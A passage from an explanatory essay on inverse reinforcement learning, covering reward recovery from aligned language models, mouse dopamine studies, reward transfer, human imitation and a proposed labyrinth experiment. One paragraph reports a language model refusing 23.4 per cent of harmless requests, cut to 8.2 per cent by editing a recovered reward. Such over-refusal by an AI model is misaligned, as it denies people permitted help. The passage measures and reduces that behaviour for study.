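Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to favour the trained version's responses over the original's. It reproduced the behaviour slightly better than the recovered reward did, so reproducing the behaviour did not require a separate reward. The copying method did worse, but it had less information because it used only the trained version's responses, without the original's for contrast.

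A separate reward is useful because it can be edited. Beigi and colleagues divided the recovered reward into features and used examples of known bad behaviour to identify the features responsible, such as stock refusal phrases. Retraining with a penalty on these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. Editing the reward therefore changed the model's behaviour as intended, but this doesn't establish that the model represented the recovered reward internally before retraining. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards could produce the same behaviour.

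In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) studied much smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they had trained to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards identified toxic text with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the reward used for training. This is good for detecting toxicity, but it also means that the recovered rewards differed from the training reward. In a simpler test, completing sentences with a single adjective, the recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic completions well, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. For that test, the researchers had selected non-toxic responses from the trained model and toxic ones from the original model, so they used their knowledge of the goal to choose the evidence.

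*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution narrowed with more data, and training a model on the average reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If those features leave out something the model responds to, the distribution can still narrow around the wrong reward.

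These methods work as well as they do partly because the researchers have the model from before training and know how the reward changed it, whereas biologists have no copy of a mouse from before it acquired its goals.

### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

When the goal is unknown, researchers can look for a measurement related to reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) compared inferred rewards with dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum of mice exploring an empty arena. The study used 159 sequences of movement syllables, apparently from the same recordings as SWIRL's arena test, and again treated the choice of the next syllable as the action.

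A mouse's dopamine varies even when it repeats the same transition, so Wu and colleagues inferred a distribution of possible rewards for each transition instead of a single number. To infer this distribution from choices, they had to assume an attitude to risk. They first tested the method on a simulated agent that disliked risk. The agent could go to a corner with a reliable reward or one with a variable reward. It chose the reliable corner in nine of ten runs, and the method correctly inferred that the other corner's reward varied. But an agent that didn't mind risk and liked the reliable corner more could have made the same choices.

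In the mice, the average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. The best results came from a family of distributions that can be skewed. This family also matched the shape of the dopamine measurements better than an older Bayesian method did. Wu and colleagues chose it because earlier studies had found such skew in dopamine, so the match in shape does not come from the behaviour alone.

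As with SWIRL's dopamine correlations, the inferred rewards could match dopamine only because both reflect how often the mice made each transition. Wu and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, a simulated agent rewarded with the recorded dopamine reproduced the mice's transitions. Transition frequencies alone may therefore predict dopamine about as well as the inferred rewards do, but Wu and colleagues compared their method only with other forms of IRL.

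A better test would compare transitions that are equally common but have different inferred rewards. If dopamine were higher for transitions with higher inferred rewards, the rewards would contain information that the frequencies do not. Even then, it would be hard to say what the mice wanted in an arena without food or water.

### Using the reward in a new environment

A reward function is supposed to remain useful when the environment changes. Villin and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with a known reward, in environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments, then measured its performance in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest shortfall from the best possible result, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the evenly varied sets, all the training environments differed from each other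 to a similar degree, while in the unevenly varied sets, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Training environments | Shortfall, evenly varied | Shortfall, unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy trained to cope with variation | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward | all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
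| Inferred reward | chosen by the program | 2.86 | 12.63 |

The inferred reward did worse than the cloned policy in both kinds of set when the demonstrations came from one environment. As with the swapped buttons, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can produce the wrong behaviour in another. The reward's shortfall was almost six times smaller with demonstrations from all ten evenly varied environments. Much of this improvement came from the variety of demonstrations, since a policy trained on several environments also did well. In the unevenly varied sets, the reward had a clear advantage only when the program chose which environments to use.

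*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines when a recovered reward will transfer to new environments. Some conditions guarantee transfer if the analyst knows the demonstrator's exact policy, but not if the analyst has only demonstrations. A reward recovered from demonstrations in at least two sufficiently different environments can transfer to any other. With demonstrations from a single environment, the guarantee covers only small changes to that environment, and only under further conditions. Most of the mouse studies use a single environment.

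An inferred reward can be useful even when part of the true reward remains unknown. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents in a 10 by 10 grid where wind, which the agents could not affect, pushed them an extra square in a random direction. The reward inferred from demonstrations under four wind patterns still differed from the true one, but it produced the best policy under a new pattern. Their general rule is that a reward transfers to a new environment if watching the same kind of demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. An analyst who knows how the environments work can check this condition in advance.

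### When people copy and when they infer a goal

People learning from demonstrations also have to decide whether to copy an action or work out its purpose. Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024), in *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, studied this choice by changing the environment. Seventeen people were asked to guide a robot across a 7 by 5 grid to a target, using as little fuel as possible. A square's appearance determined how much fuel the robot used there or marked the square as a target, and participants had to work out these meanings from five demonstrations of efficient routes. In each of 32 trials, they guided the robot first on the demonstrated layout and then on a new one where the meanings stayed the same.

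Ibs and colleagues compared the participants' moves with those of two models. An IRL model inferred the costs and planned a route, while an imitation model chose the action demonstrated in similar surroundings, defined by the robot's square and its four neighbours. The participants and the IRL model both made fewer poor moves than the imitation model on both layouts, and the IRL model generally predicted the participants' moves better. On the new layouts, imitation explained only 19 of 224 routes better than the IRL model did. Sixteen of these came from trials with more than seven features to learn about, so people may copy when the goal is hard to work out.

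The task encouraged people to infer a goal. The instructions mentioned a target and fuel costs, so participants already knew what kind of goal to look for. Copying would also often have failed on the new layout. Ibs and colleagues note that a 2019 study with similar tasks found more imitation. Their imitation model was also quite limited, since it didn't account for the broader patterns a person might copy, such as always following the grey squares.

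### A protocol for the mouse in the labyrinth

Experimenters could apply the same method to the labyrinth. At least three explanations fit a thirsty mouse's fast runs to the water port. The mouse may want water, it may like the place where the port is, or it may be repeating a practised series of turns. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results from moving the port, blocking the usual route and letting the mouse drink its fill.

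| Explanation | After the port moves | When the usual route is blocked | After the mouse drinks its fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants water | Runs to the new port | Takes another route | Mostly stops running to the port |
| Likes the place | Runs to the old location | Takes another route | Keeps running there |
| Repeats practised turns | Runs to the old location | Keeps trying the blocked corridor or wanders | Keeps running there |

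The experimenter should fit the models on ordinary nights and write down their predictions before making any change. The port should be dry during the test runs, because each drop could teach the mouse something new.

**Moving the port.** The new port should be in the other half of the maze, as far from the entrance as the old one, so that the predictions differ at the first junction. A mouse that wants water will still go to the old location if it doesn't know about the move, so the experimenter needs to let it find the new port and drink there before testing a run from the entrance.

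With the discount factor of 0.9 and noise scale of 0.1 from the earlier example, a mouse that wants water turns towards the new port 61 per cent of the time, towards the old location about 20 per cent and back about 20 per cent. For a mouse with either of the other motives, the first two figures swap. Suppose that, on their first test runs, six of ten mice turn towards the new port, two towards the old location and two go back. This result is about 89 times more probable if the mice want water than if they have either of the other motives. Only each mouse's first run should count, because later runs may reflect what it learned during the test.

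**Blocking the route.** The labyrinth has no loops, so blocking a corridor on the way to the port would cut the port off. The experimenter must first open a second, longer route and give the mice time to explore it. Once the mice settle on the shorter route, the experimenter blocks it and watches what they do at the barrier. If the detour has four junctions with three arms each, a mouse choosing at random would get through without a mistake only once in 81 attempts. Pereira and colleagues' mice found short paths through new layouts from the first day, so it is reasonable to expect a mouse with a destination in mind to take the detour.

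**Letting the mouse drink its fill.** If Jha and colleagues' water state reflects thirst, it should be active much less of the time when the mouse drinks as much as it wants before entering the maze. Their model alone cannot predict this drop, because its switching rule does not take thirst as an input. The mouse may also rest more and visit every part of the maze less often, so the experimenter should compare its visits to the port with its visits to similar dead ends.

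If the water port is moved, the fitted models predict a run to its new location only when the analyst has attached the reward to water instead of to turns or numbered nodes, whatever the models' states are called. Attaching the reward to water adds a claim about what the mouse wants, and moving the port would test that claim.

The same changes could help explain exploration. In random mazes, Villin and colleagues' program often chose layouts where every goal was out of reach, because the demonstrator's behaviour there showed whether the remaining squares had any reward. Closing off the port would be a similar test for the mice. If they still favoured the outer edge, water could not be the immediate reason. Releasing them from different junctions would then help show whether they were heading for the edge or ending up there through their turning habits.

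Long training can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit, so the experimenter should test some mice after a few successful runs and others after many. If the mice with little training ran to the new port and those with more training ran to the old location, the label "wants water" would fit the early runs but not the later ones, even if a model assigned both to the same hidden state.
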